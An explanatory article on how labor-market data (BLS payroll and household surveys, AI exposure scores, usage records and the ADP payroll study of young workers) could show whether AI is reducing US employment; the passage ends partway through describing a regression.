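# What labor-market data could show whether AI is cutting US employment

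## What the monthly jobs report and the participation rate can show

Software that writes text and code came into wide use in the United States after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists have disagreed since then about whether this software reduces the number of workers employers need. Much of the argument starts from the monthly jobs report of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that counts jobs and unemployed people.

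Showing whether AI has cut employment requires comparing actual employment, which BLS measures, with what employment would have been without AI. Nobody can observe that baseline, so it has to be estimated.

$$\text{effect of AI} = \text{actual employment} - \text{baseline employment}$$

Employment can grow even if AI is cutting jobs. Employers added an average of 47,000 jobs a month in the three months to November 2026 (Berger, 2026, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*). If they would have added 80,000 a month without AI, then AI reduced the monthly gain by 33,000. If they would have added only 20,000, AI increased it by 27,000.

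The official definitions matter here, because they decide where a displaced worker turns up. Take the population aged 16 and over, leaving out the armed forces and people in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes, and call it P. The employed (E) did some paid work in the survey week or were temporarily away from a job. The unemployed (U) had no job, were available for one, and had looked for one in the previous four weeks. The labor force is E + U. Then:

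$$\text{participation rate} = \frac{E+U}{P} \qquad \text{unemployment rate} = \frac{U}{E+U} \qquad \text{employment rate} = \frac{E}{P}$$

Someone who loses a job to AI and keeps looking for work raises the unemployment rate. If they stop looking, they are counted as out of the labor force after four weeks without a search, which lowers the participation rate and can also lower the unemployment rate.

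### Two surveys

The jobs report combines two surveys whose results often differ. For the payroll survey, BLS asks roughly 120,000 businesses and government agencies how many people were on their payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. The survey counts jobs, so a nurse with two employers is counted twice. It excludes farm workers and most self-employed people. BLS publishes the counts by industry and doesn't ask about occupation, so an accountant who works for a hospital is counted under health care.

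For the household survey, Census Bureau interviewers contact about 60,000 households and ask what each adult did during a given week. The survey counts people, including the self-employed, and is the source of the unemployment and participation rates. Neither it nor the payroll survey records AI use, but the household survey is more useful for studying AI because it records age and occupation. However, its sample includes very few people in their early twenties in any one occupation.

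Both surveys have sampling error. BLS puts the margin of error at 90% confidence at about 120,000 jobs for the monthly change in payroll employment, about 600,000 people for the monthly change in household employment, and about 0.2 percentage point for the unemployment rate.

Payroll figures also change after publication, as late replies come in. In its November 2026 report, BLS cut September's gain from 60,000 jobs to 3,000 and October's from 165,000 to 144,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes the official tables. Once a year BLS also checks the survey against state government records. The check published in February 2026 reduced job growth for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, according to *Job Growth Was Overstated in 2025, but 2026 Has Strong Start* (2026). Anyone who had compared 2025 with a baseline in the month before that revision would have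 been wrong by about 400,000 jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

### November 2026

Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000, yet the unemployment rate also fell, to 4.0%. *'Welcome to the new zero'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives household figures that show how both could happen. Household employment rose by 22,000 and the labor force shrank by 178,000, so the number of unemployed people must have fallen by about 200,000. The participation rate slipped to 61.8%.

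These changes and the 96,000-job gap between the forecast and the result are all within the margins of error. BLS called payrolls "essentially unchanged", as quoted in Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026).

Even exact numbers would not show why employment changed. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who thought the report "awesomely strong". He reasoned that most people who want work have it, so employers cannot find anyone to hire. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute read the same release as weak, for reasons she gives in *A weakening labor market*. The industry figures don't settle the cause either. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and government lost 12,000, but neither is where one would first expect chatbots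 to replace staff. Manufacturing gained 13,000, which Rainey credits partly to investment in AI. Any estimate of AI's net effect on employment has to include the jobs created by that investment.

The fall of 1 million in the labor force over the year, the most alarming number in the coverage, is mostly an artifact of new population estimates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) weights the household survey to match the Census Bureau's population estimates, and each January it adopts new estimates without revising earlier months. *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (BLS, 2026) shows that the latest estimates would have reduced the December 2025 labor force by 1.4 million and the participation rate from 62.1% to 61.7%, while leaving the unemployment rate unchanged. The Census Bureau had found fewer men aged 25 to 54 and more women over 65 than it had assumed.

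Any comparison of late 2025 with late 2026 crosses that break. BLS also publishes an experimental series that spreads the correction over the earlier years. Berger points out that the labor force in that series grew by 337,000 over the year, still a sharp slowdown from more than 1 million the year before. That estimate may change again, because the population figures behind the 2026 survey are short-term projections and new Census estimates are due within weeks.

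### Ageing

The participation rate can fall a long way because the population is aging, even if the rate within each age group stays the same. Suppose 80% of younger adults and 40% of older adults are in the labor force, and older adults make up 35% of the adult population. The overall rate is 0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 40 = 66%. If the older share rises to 38% and nothing else changes, the rate falls to 0.62 × 80 + 0.38 × 40 = 64.8%. In a population of 275 million, about the current American figure, that 1.2-point drop means 3.3 million fewer people in the labor force. A reader who saw only the overall rate might easily attribute the drop to AI.

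The standard way to separate the two is a decomposition, which the Atlanta Fed's *digging deeper into declining labor force participation* (2025) sets out. Write $p_{i,t}$ for group $i$'s share of the population at time $t$ and $r_{i,t}$ for its participation rate. The change in the overall rate is then

$$\sum_i \left[(p_{i,t}-p_{i,t-1})\,r_{i,t-1} + (r_{i,t}-r_{i,t-1})\,p_{i,t}\right]$$

The first term is the effect of population mix, and the second is the effect of behavior within groups. In the invented case, the mix term is −0.03 × 80 + 0.03 × 40 = −1.2 points, and the behavior term is zero. Any effect of AI on participation would appear in the behavior term, along with the effects of early retirement, college enrollment, illness, and anything else that changes people's willingness or ability to work.

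How much of a change in participation the formula attributes to aging depends on how narrow the age groups are. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that participation among everyone aged 55 and older will fall from 38.1% in 2025 to 36.7% in 2035. It also projects that participation will rise within each part of that group, from 66.6% to 69.5% at ages 55 to 64, from 26.7% to 29.1% at ages 65 to 74, and from 8.5% to 10.1% over age 75. The overall rate falls only because the group's members are getting older, but if the formula used a single "55 and older" group, it would count the drop as a change in behavior.

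In July 2026 the official participation rate was 61.4%, down 0.8 point in a year and the lowest since 1976 outside the pandemic. Axios' *Aging U.S. demographics jolt labor market data* (2026) reported that the research group Employ America attributed 0.55 point of the fall to the shift toward older Americans. Some of that 0.55 point presumably reflects the January data revision, which falls within the year being compared. For the shorter period from December to June, the St. Louis Fed attributed 43% of the decline to the revision and another 16% to continuing ageing.

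Employ America's figure leaves about a quarter of a point unexplained, or nearly 700,000 people. The effect of AI could be larger than this, since something else may have been pushing participation up at the same time. It could also be smaller, since the rate was back at 61.8% by November, which suggests that part of July's fall was noise.

Limiting the data to people aged 25 to 54 excludes most students and retirees and removes most of the effect of population ageing. This group's participation rate was 83.6% in 2025, against 80.9% in 2015 and 82.8% in 2005. Its employment rate was 80.7% in November 2026, the same as in March, and the March rate matched the 2024 average, according to Employ America's *estimating implied breakeven nonfarm payroll growth using the household survey* (2026). This stability is the best evidence in the jobs report so far against large-scale displacement. It doesn't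 rule out a smaller effect, or an effect on people just starting work, which is the subject of the ADP payroll study of young workers. Even a flat rate would mean lost employment if the rate would otherwise have risen.

### Immigration

Ageing mainly distorts the participation rate, while immigration distorts the job count by changing how fast the labor force grows. If the labor force grows by ΔL people a month, employment has to grow by (1 − u)ΔL to hold the unemployment rate at u. Economists call this breakeven job growth. With unemployment at 4%, breakeven is 96,000 jobs a month if the labor force grows by 100,000 a month, and zero if the labor force isn't growing.

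Wendy Edelberg, Stan Veuger and Tara Watson, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration Flows, 2025–2028* (2026), estimate that more people left the United States than arrived in 2025, and project net migration of between −890,000 and −340,000 in 2026. Dallas Fed work described by Lichtenberg found that breakeven job growth peaked at about 250,000 a month in 2023 and averaged about −3,000 a month in the last five months of 2025. Murray and Vidangos of the Federal Reserve Board reach a similar conclusion in *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth* (2026). In a passage quoted in Axios' *The labor market's new norm swings between job gains and losses* (2026), they write that a month with 100,000 fewer jobs "would not be unusual" in 2026, even in a healthy economy.

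The slowdown in job growth is weak evidence of an AI effect. Average monthly gains fell from 166,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 17,000 after the middle of 2025, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Monetary Policy in a Slow (to No) Growth Labor Market* (2026), while unemployment rose only slightly. If job growth had slowed only because employers wanted fewer workers, unemployment should have risen much more.

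The same arithmetic could also hide an AI effect. If AI reduced hiring while lower immigration reduced the number of people looking for work, unemployment would stay low and the two changes would be hard to tell apart. A precise breakeven figure would help, but estimates vary widely. *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?* (Wolfers, 2026) lists figures from slightly below zero (Dallas Fed) through 20,000 (Brookings and the American Enterprise Institute) to 77,000 jobs a month (Kansas City Fed). That range is about 80,000 jobs a month, or nearly a million a year.

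### Official projections as baselines

A baseline for 2030 or 2050 has to come from a projection. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) is an attractive source because it assumes full employment in the target year and technology advancing at its historical pace. Those assumptions roughly describe an economy without unusual effects from AI, at least in the totals (the projections by occupation are a separate matter).

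The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that overall participation will fall from 62.4% in 2025 to 61.1% in 2035, and participation at ages 25 to 54 from 83.6% to 82.9%. A straight line between the two overall figures gives about 61.8% for 2030, a level the official rate had already reached in November 2026. But the 62.4% starting point probably predates the January revision, which lowered the rate by 0.4 point. The bureau's 2025 labor force figure of 170.8 million is close to the uncorrected count for December 2025 (170.7 million) and well above the corrected one (169.3 million). Subtracting 0.4 point from the projection gives a path that starts at 62.0% and reaches roughly 61.4% in 2030, which is below the November 2026 rate.

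The number of workers is harder to project than the participation rate. BLS projects that the labor force will grow by 5.5 million by 2035. Alison Felix of the Kansas City Fed projects that it will decline slightly by 2030 and more substantially by 2045. She holds participation at its 2025 level within each age group, lets the population age, and adds the immigration projected by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's budget analyst. Even her projection may be too high for the near term, because it uses CBO's figure of 574,000 net immigrants in 2026, and the Edelberg, Veuger and Watson range for that year is 0.9 to 1.5 million lower.

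The Economic Policy Institute used CBO data to calculate that the population aged 20 to 64 would be 203.7 million in 2030 with the immigration CBO projects and 200.9 million with no net immigration. The gap grows to 6.7 million by 2035. A baseline for 2050 would have to extend the same assumptions another fifteen years, which is a good reason to state it as a participation rate by age group rather than as a number of jobs.

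Projections of participation rates have also missed badly. Working from 2006 data, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected an overall rate of 65.5% for 2016 in its table *Civilian labor force participation rates by sex, age, race, and Hispanic origin*. The actual rate in 2015 was 62.7%, after a deep recession that the projection method does not try to foresee. A later projection missed in the other direction. The BLS table *Labor force participation rate, by age group* shows a projected rate of 81.6% for ages 25 to 54 in 2026, but the rate had reached 83.6% by 2025. Because projections have missed by two or three points over a decade, a rate one point below the projection for 2035 would not by itself be evidence of AI's effect.

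### The missing white-collar jobs

Another way to build a baseline is to extend a past trend. The Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, did this in their November 2026 report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They drew a line through white-collar employment from 2005 to 2019 and extended it to the present. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that the line reaches 33.4 million jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million.

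The 31.9 million figure is a measured count, but the 1.5 million figure depends on the baseline chosen. Irwin and Brown also report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, or about 3.5%. These figures are enough to calculate the result under other baselines.

| Baseline for late 2026 | White-collar jobs expected | Jobs missing |
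|---|---|---|
| 2005–19 trend (the published estimate) | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| 2005–19 trend, with growth 0.3 point a year slower after 2019 | 32.7 million | 0.8 million |
| No growth after April 2023 | 32.6 million | 0.7 million |
| Same growth as the rest of the economy after April 2023 | 33.7 million | 1.8 million |

If trend growth had slowed by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019, no jobs would be missing. There is also no obvious reason to start the trend line in 2005. The period includes a financial crisis and a long recovery, and a line starting in 2010, at the bottom of the slump, would probably be steeper and the gap larger.

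Slower growth in the labor force does not fully explain the shortfall; something changed for white-collar jobs in particular. By the Kansas City Fed's figures, the labor force grew by more than 8 million between 2018 and 2025, at least as fast as in the decade after 2005, and employers outside white-collar work kept adding people after April 2023.

The researchers think employers never hired these workers, rather than laying them off. They caution that AI may not explain the whole gap, and name higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The timing gives these other causes some support. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and white-collar employment was already falling after April 2023, when ChatGPT was five months old and few firms could have reorganised their work around it. But the decline has now lasted three and a half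 years, and over-hiring in 2021 and 2022 becomes a less convincing explanation the longer it continues.

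## AI exposure scores, usage data and official job projections

Neither monthly survey records AI use, so researchers look for an AI effect by comparing occupations. If AI is cutting jobs, employment should weaken most in the occupations whose work AI does best. To make the comparison, researchers give each occupation a score, usually called its exposure. Most of these scores start from O\*NET, a Department of Labor database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into roughly 19,000 tasks. For example, one task for online merchants is e-mailing customers to confirm that an order has shipped.

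### What AI could do

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the score that economists use most. They asked whether a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. A task is in class E1 if the model alone could do this, in E2 if it would need extra software built around it, and in E0 otherwise. The authors' intermediate measure, β, gives E2 tasks half weight:

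$$\beta = \text{share of tasks in E1} + 0.5 \times \text{share of tasks in E2}$$

A hypothetical job with ten equally weighted tasks, three in E1, four in E2 and three in E0, would score 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. But O\*NET marks some tasks as core to the job, and Eloundou and colleagues usually give those twice the weight. If only the three E1 tasks and two of the E2 tasks were core, the score would be 0.6.

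The half weight is a judgment about how much the extra software would cost to build, and the headline results depend heavily on it. By the human raters' labels, 3% of US workers have more than half their tasks exposed if only E1 counts, and up to 49% do if E2 also counts in full. The weight can also change which of two indexes shows higher exposure. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a re-estimated index gives higher average exposure than its benchmark when only direct exposure counts, but lower once tasks needing extra software get a weight of 0.25 or more.

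The ratings are also debatable. The labels came from Eloundou and colleagues, annotators who had reviewed OpenAI's models, and GPT-4, but not from people who do the jobs. For β, the human and GPT-4 labels matched on about two-thirds of tasks. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which three newer models applied the same rubric and produced average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6.

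Other rubrics give averages that vary less between models. For *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three models scored the same 17,951 occupation-task pairs after setting aside tasks they judged physically infeasible for AI. Their occupation averages were 29, 29 and 33. This newer score has a correlation of about 0.91 with β, but only about 0.4 among the tasks judged physically feasible.

So the two scores agree mainly on which work is physical, and much less on which desk jobs are most exposed. An employment study that uses them to compare the most and least exposed occupations is largely comparing desk work with manual work. Interest rates, immigration and the end of the pandemic hiring boom also affect those two kinds of work differently.

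### What people use AI for

AI companies have records of what people ask their systems to do. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes an analysis of its records as the Anthropic Economic Index. The original version, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), used Claude to match each of one million conversations to the O\*NET task it most resembled. A task counted as having AI use if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. About 36% of occupations had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and about 4% had it in at least three-quarters.

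Handa and colleagues also classified 43% of conversations with Claude as "automative", meaning that the user handed over a task or kept pasting error messages back until the code worked. In the other 57%, which they called "augmentative", the user refined a draft with Claude, learned something from it, or had it check their work. These labels describe individual conversations, so they don't show whether a whole job is being automated. Someone who delegates one task may have more time for the rest, and users may rework Claude's output after the chat.

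Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) of Anthropic, in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined these records with the Eloundou ratings to produce a score they call observed exposure. In outline, it is

$$\text{observed exposure} = \sum_t h_t\,c_t\,v_t$$

where $h_t$ is the share of working time that task $t$ takes. The term $c_t$ is 1 if the task is feasible by the Eloundou rating and has enough work-related use in Claude's records, and 0 otherwise. The weight $v_t$ is 1 for fully automated use and 0.5 for augmentative use. Suppose the ten tasks of the invented job take equal time, and the records show automated use for one of them and augmentative use for three. Its observed exposure is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, half its β.

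The gap is wider in the real data. In computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical figure is 94% and the observed figure is 33%. Part of that gap is work people still do without AI, and part is presumably work they do with another company's AI.

Microsoft's version comes from Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*. They matched US conversations with the free Bing Copilot chatbot to 332 "work activities", which are broader than tasks and common to many occupations. They did this separately for the user's goal and for what the AI did. If someone asks for help with a broken computer, the user is resolving a computer problem and the AI is giving advice. The score for occupation $i$ is

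$$a_i = \sum_j \mathbf{1}[f_j \ge 0.0005]\; c_j\, s_j\, w_{ij}$$

$f_j$ is activity $j$'s share of Copilot use, and the bracket drops any activity whose share is below 0.05%. $c_j$ is the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the task, $s_j$ is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and $w_{ij}$ is the activity's importance to occupation $i$. An activity with an importance weight of 0.2, a completion rate of 80% and a moderate-or-better share of 50% adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08. The published score averages the user and AI versions, and the AI version leaves out physical tasks.

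The choice of a 0.05% cutoff barely affects how occupations rank, but it determines how much of their work counts as covered. Tomlinson and colleagues show that with a cutoff of 1%, almost no workers have half their work covered by Copilot use, while with a cutoff of 0.01%, almost all do. Usage records alone therefore can't support a statement such as "AI now covers 40% of jobs."

Some of the rankings are odd too. Baggage porters, bellhops and concierges score 0.30 as a group, about the same as computer occupations (0.29). Legal support workers score 0.06, the same as agricultural workers, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists paralegals among the occupations whose growth AI is likely to limit.

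| Measure | Records | Highest-ranked work | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Economic Index (Handa and colleagues) | 1 million Claude conversations, December 2024 and January 2025 | Computer and mathematical work (37% of use), then arts and media (10%) | 2025, with further reports including one in March 2026 |
| Observed exposure (Massenkoff and McCrory) | Claude conversations and requests sent by other companies' software, 2025 | Computer programmers (75%), customer service representatives, data entry keyers (67%) | March 2026 |
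| AI applicability (Tomlinson and colleagues) | About 200,000 Copilot conversations, January to September 2024 | Interpreters and translators, writers and authors, and mathematicians are among the top ten | 2025, revised in 2026 |

Each of the three measures covers only one company's users, and Claude's users do more coding while ChatGPT's do more writing. None of the measures shows who was asking. As Handa and colleagues point out, a question about nutrition may come from a dietitian or from someone planning dinner. Their sample also excluded Anthropic's business customers and included users worldwide, while O\*NET describes American jobs.

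Records from workplace software solve part of this problem. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined M365 Copilot, which people at more than a million companies use almost entirely for work. It found that use was broad but uneven across occupations, and was shifting from search-like questions toward writing and communication. In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report*, 49% of more than 100,000 M365 Copilot chats supported analysis, problem-solving and other cognitive work. Both studies cover only Microsoft's customers.

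Usage also depends on how quickly organizations adopt AI. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that usage data can severely understate what AI can do in sectors that are slow to adopt it, and so should complement capability scores rather than replace them.

The main limitation of usage records is that they contain no employment outcomes, so Massenkoff and McCrory had to match their scores to the household survey to look for any. It also isn't obvious in advance whether AI would raise or lower employment. Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers. Banks then opened more branches because each was cheaper to run, and the number of tellers rose.

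### The four BLS categories

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics combined five sources into a single label for each occupation, using the method described in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. Two are the observed exposure and Microsoft scores. The other three rate what AI could do: the Eloundou scores, a similar set by Eisfeldt and colleagues rated by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and an older score by Felten, Raj and Seamans. The older score is based on a survey that asked whether ten uses of AI were related to the abilities a job requires.

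BLS converts each source's scores to percentile ranks between 0 and 1. It then takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two usage ranks. For example, an occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and usage ranks of 0.7 and 0.5 gets the pair (0.8, 0.6). BLS then uses a clustering algorithm to group occupations with similar pairs into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. Some sources lack scores for some occupations, so BLS estimated 211 of the 4,155 ranks.

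The five sources overlap because three of them depend on one 2023 rubric, the Eloundou framework. Eisfeldt and colleagues use it, and observed exposure counts only tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible. If the Eloundou and Eisfeldt ranks are close together, the theoretical median will also be close to them, whatever the Felten score is.

Ranks also discard levels. If AI became able to do twice as much of the work in every occupation, no occupation's rank would change.

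BLS warns that a category does not forecast employment, wages, productivity or AI adoption, or estimate how many workers AI will replace. The categories don't distinguish uses of AI that automate work from uses that complement it, and the theoretical scores assume AI is no more capable than it was in mid-2023. The categories are a reasonable way to sort occupations before looking at employment data, but they contain no evidence about what happened to employment.

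### Why the job projections cannot show an overall loss

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) released the categories alongside its job projections for 2025 to 2035. It projects that total employment will grow by 3.5%, from 170.3 million to 176.2 million, after growing 10.9% in the previous decade. It expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs, or 4.0%, the largest loss of any occupational group, partly because of AI-powered tools. It expects computer and mathematical occupations, which rank high on most exposure measures, to grow by 7.3%, partly because employers will need people to build and run AI systems. In BLS's view, then, high exposure does not necessarily mean job loss.

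The total cannot reveal a loss of jobs to AI because the full-employment assumption rules one out. BLS sets employment roughly equal to the projected labor force, $L$, minus the "frictional" unemployment, $u^*$, of people moving between jobs:

$$\text{employment in 2035} \approx (1-u^*)\,L_{2035}$$

This equation has no term for AI. If AI let employers do without a million clerks, a projection that took this into account would show a million fewer clerks and about a million more people in other work. But some of those clerks might spend years unemployed or give up looking for work.

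If BLS assumed much faster growth in output per worker, spread evenly across industries, it would project higher output but the same employment. Uneven growth would move jobs between industries, but BLS has no data to estimate how growth would differ among them. It acknowledges that if technology advances much faster than in the past, its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results".

The projections for single occupations have a different problem as a baseline, because they already include some effect of AI. If office employment fell by the projected 4.0% by 2035, a comparison with the projection would show no AI effect, even though AI might have caused much of the fall.

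The same problem weakens one of the checks on observed exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory found that for every 10 points of observed exposure, BLS's projected growth for 2024 to 2034 was 0.6 point lower, while β alone showed no such relationship. They treat this as some validation of their score. But BLS had already lowered its expectations for customer service representatives because of AI, and that occupation ranks second in observed exposure. The correlation may only show that Anthropic and BLS expect AI to affect similar occupations. Massenkoff and McCrory also note that past official forecasts by occupation had little predictive value beyond a straight-line extension of earlier trends.

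### The 18 flagged occupations

In November 2024, BLS named 18 occupations that it thought AI could reasonably be expected to affect. They include customer service representatives, credit clerks, and several kinds of secretaries and sales workers, and account for about 10 million jobs. According to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, employment in the group fell 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose 0.8%. Excluding medical secretaries, employment in the group fell 1.6%, the second annual decline in a row.

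These figures come from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey, which is not well suited to year-to-year comparison. BLS designed it to give a detailed snapshot of occupations. Each annual estimate combines six samples of employers, taken every six months over three years, so consecutive estimates share about two-thirds of their samples. This overlap blurs the timing of any change. Changes in how employers describe jobs can also look like hiring or job loss.

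The group figures with and without medical secretaries are consistent only if medical secretaries gained roughly 125,000 jobs, or about 15%, in one year. BLS had projected growth of 4.2% over ten years. Health care is hiring, but some employers may also have begun reporting general secretaries as medical ones. If so, the figure that excludes medical secretaries exaggerates the decline in the rest of the group.

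The decline in customer service is harder to explain away. The occupation lost 130,180 jobs, or 4.8%, which is most of the net loss in the 17 occupations. BLS had projected a loss of 153,700 over the decade to 2034. Massenkoff and McCrory also report that customer service tasks appear increasingly often in the requests that companies' software sends to Claude, which is where automation would be expected. The steepest percentage declines since May 2022, the last survey before ChatGPT, are less informative because they are in small occupations. Employment of credit authorizers and clerks fell by 26.2%, for example, but there were only about 12,000 of them in 2024.

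Even the customer service figure doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Automated phone systems were limiting demand for these workers long before ChatGPT, and moving call centers abroad would produce the same decline. BLS also chose the 18 occupations partly because it expected AI to reduce demand for them, and several were already under pressure from older software. A fair test would have to compare their job losses with their employment trend before November 2022, and ideally follow the same employers throughout.

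## The ADP payroll study of young workers

Payroll records let researchers follow the same employers over time while knowing each worker's age and occupation. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) of Stanford University used the records of ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They found that since ChatGPT's release, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown in the rest. The first version came out in August 2025, and the August 2026 version has data through June 2026. The authors present the results as "early, descriptive indicators" and do not claim to have measured AI's effect on employment.

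### Who is in the data

ADP's clients employ more than 26 million people in the United States. The study covers 3.5 to 5 million of them each month, all full-time workers under 70 at firms with ADP payroll records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. In the 2025 data, 250,000 to 350,000 of these workers were aged 22 to 25. The household survey, by comparison, reaches between 23 and 48 software developers of that age a month.

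The main sample leaves out part-time and temporary workers, the self-employed, and everyone at a firm that opened, closed or changed payroll provider during the period. If young people have moved from established companies to start-ups, the sample would show only the decline at established companies. The sample includes few firms with fewer than 10 employees, too many manufacturers and wholesalers, and too few shops and restaurants. Firms that survive also tend to grow faster, and employment in the sample rose 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, twice the national rate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report similar patterns by age and exposure when they include part-time workers or let firms enter and leave the sample.

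About 30% of the records have no job title, so the researchers can't assign them an exposure score. They used to drop these workers. In the 2026 version, they fill in the worker's most recent known occupation or, if there is none, the next one on record. They conclude that this choice doesn't drive their findings, and the pattern does appear either way, but its size changes. Among 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment fell 12% with the full method, 7% using only earlier titles, and 8% with no filling. Using later titles lowers measured growth almost automatically, because it can add workers to the count for November 2022 but not to the count for June 2026, when the data end. This should happen at every level of exposure, so it probably distorts the gap between more and less exposed occupations less than it distorts the decline itself.

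ADP supplied the data. It also belongs to the corporate affiliate program of the authors' lab, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and sponsors an unrelated research project. ADP may review the paper to avoid releasing confidential information. Outside researchers can't get the underlying records, but the lab and ADP's research arm publish monthly results by occupation in the *Canaries Dashboard*.

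### The 19% shortfall

The authors rank occupations by β, the Eloundou score, and divide them into quintiles. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and rose about 10% in the other three. Had the exposed occupations kept pace, they would have reached 1.10 times their starting level. They reached 0.89 times that level, which gives the headline figure:

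$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} = 1 - 0.81 = 19\%$$

Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The two most exposed quintiles held 57% of the age group's jobs, so the group's total employment fell by roughly 2% (0.57 × −11% + 0.43 × 10%).

The measure also counts a move between exposed and other occupations twice, as a loss in one group and a gain in the other. If 100 young workers are split between 57 in exposed occupations and 43 in others, and three of the 57 switch groups, the ratio becomes (54/57) ÷ (46/43) = 0.89, an 11% shortfall even though all 100 still have jobs. Such moves could explain some of the observed gap, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that moves into less exposed work did not fully offset the decline.

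The payroll data show no sign of economy-wide displacement. Across all ages, employment rose about 6% in the sample and about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and experienced workers show no comparable gap between more and less exposed occupations. A shortfall among young workers is consistent with this overall growth because they hold a small share of jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab sample in November 2022. Even if AI caused their entire shortfall, the missing jobs would amount to slightly less than 1% of total employment in the sample, too few to stand out in the monthly jobs report.

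### Fewer hires rather than more departures

Employment in an age group changes in three ways:

$$E_t = E_{t-1} + \text{hires} - \text{separations} + \text{net moves}$$

Net moves are the number of workers who enter the group through a birthday or a change of occupation, minus the number who leave it that way. Suppose an occupation employs 100 people aged 22 to 25. In a normal year, 30 leave their employers, the group loses a net 25 as workers turn 26 and others turn 22, and employers hire 55, so the total stays at 100. If hires fall to 45, the total drops to 93 even if the number leaving their employers also falls, to 27.

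In the ADP records, hiring and separation rates have both fallen for every age group since 2022. Among young workers, separation rates fell at least as much in the most exposed quintile as in the least exposed one, but a gap opened between the two quintiles' hiring rates. Moves between age groups and occupations did not change enough to explain the divergence.

Layoff counts don't capture a drop in hiring, because people who aren't hired haven't lost a job. For the same reason, they often can't claim unemployment insurance. In the household survey, they may count as unemployed or as outside the labor force. A drop in hiring doesn't establish that AI is the cause, however, because employers who face high interest rates or have too many staff also stop hiring before they start firing.

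### Automating use and pay

The study's most direct evidence on the cause comes from data on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues entered three measures from Anthropic's Claude records into one regression: how much people use Claude for an occupation's tasks, how much of that use is automating, and how much is complementary. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 points lower for each additional standard deviation of automating use. The other two measures had no statistically significant effect. The automating effect shrank with age and was close to zero for workers over 40. Newer usage data gave similar results.

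Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern. But the measures may also group occupations by traits that have little to do with AI. In the March 2025 data, the occupations with the most complementary use of AI included chief executives, registered nurses and general maintenance workers, and demand for young nurses depends partly on things unrelated to AI.

Employment among the most exposed young workers also fell most, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most relative to the size of their workforce. ADP removes the firms' identities, so the authors could not check whether firms that adopted AI hired less than other firms.

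Pay trends barely differ by exposure to AI. Average base pay could mislead, because it can rise when a firm stops hiring juniors and keeps its longer-serving, better-paid staff. The study therefore examines people who stayed in their jobs separately from new hires, and finds only small differences in both groups. Base pay excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in highly exposed, well-paid work. If employers wanted fewer young workers, those workers' pay would probably fall eventually, whether the cause was AI or interest rates, so the pay data don't favor either explanation.

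### How the headline changed

The headline figure was 13% in August 2025, 16% in November 2025 and 19% in August 2026, but the last figure isn't comparable with the first two. Those came from a regression that compares workers within the same firm, while the 19% comes from the simple calculation above. By that calculation, the figure rose from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later.

The regression models employment $y$ at firm $f$ in exposure quintile $q$ and month $t$ as

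$$\log E[y_{f,q,t}] = \alpha_{f,q} + \beta_{f,t} + \gamma_{q,t}$$

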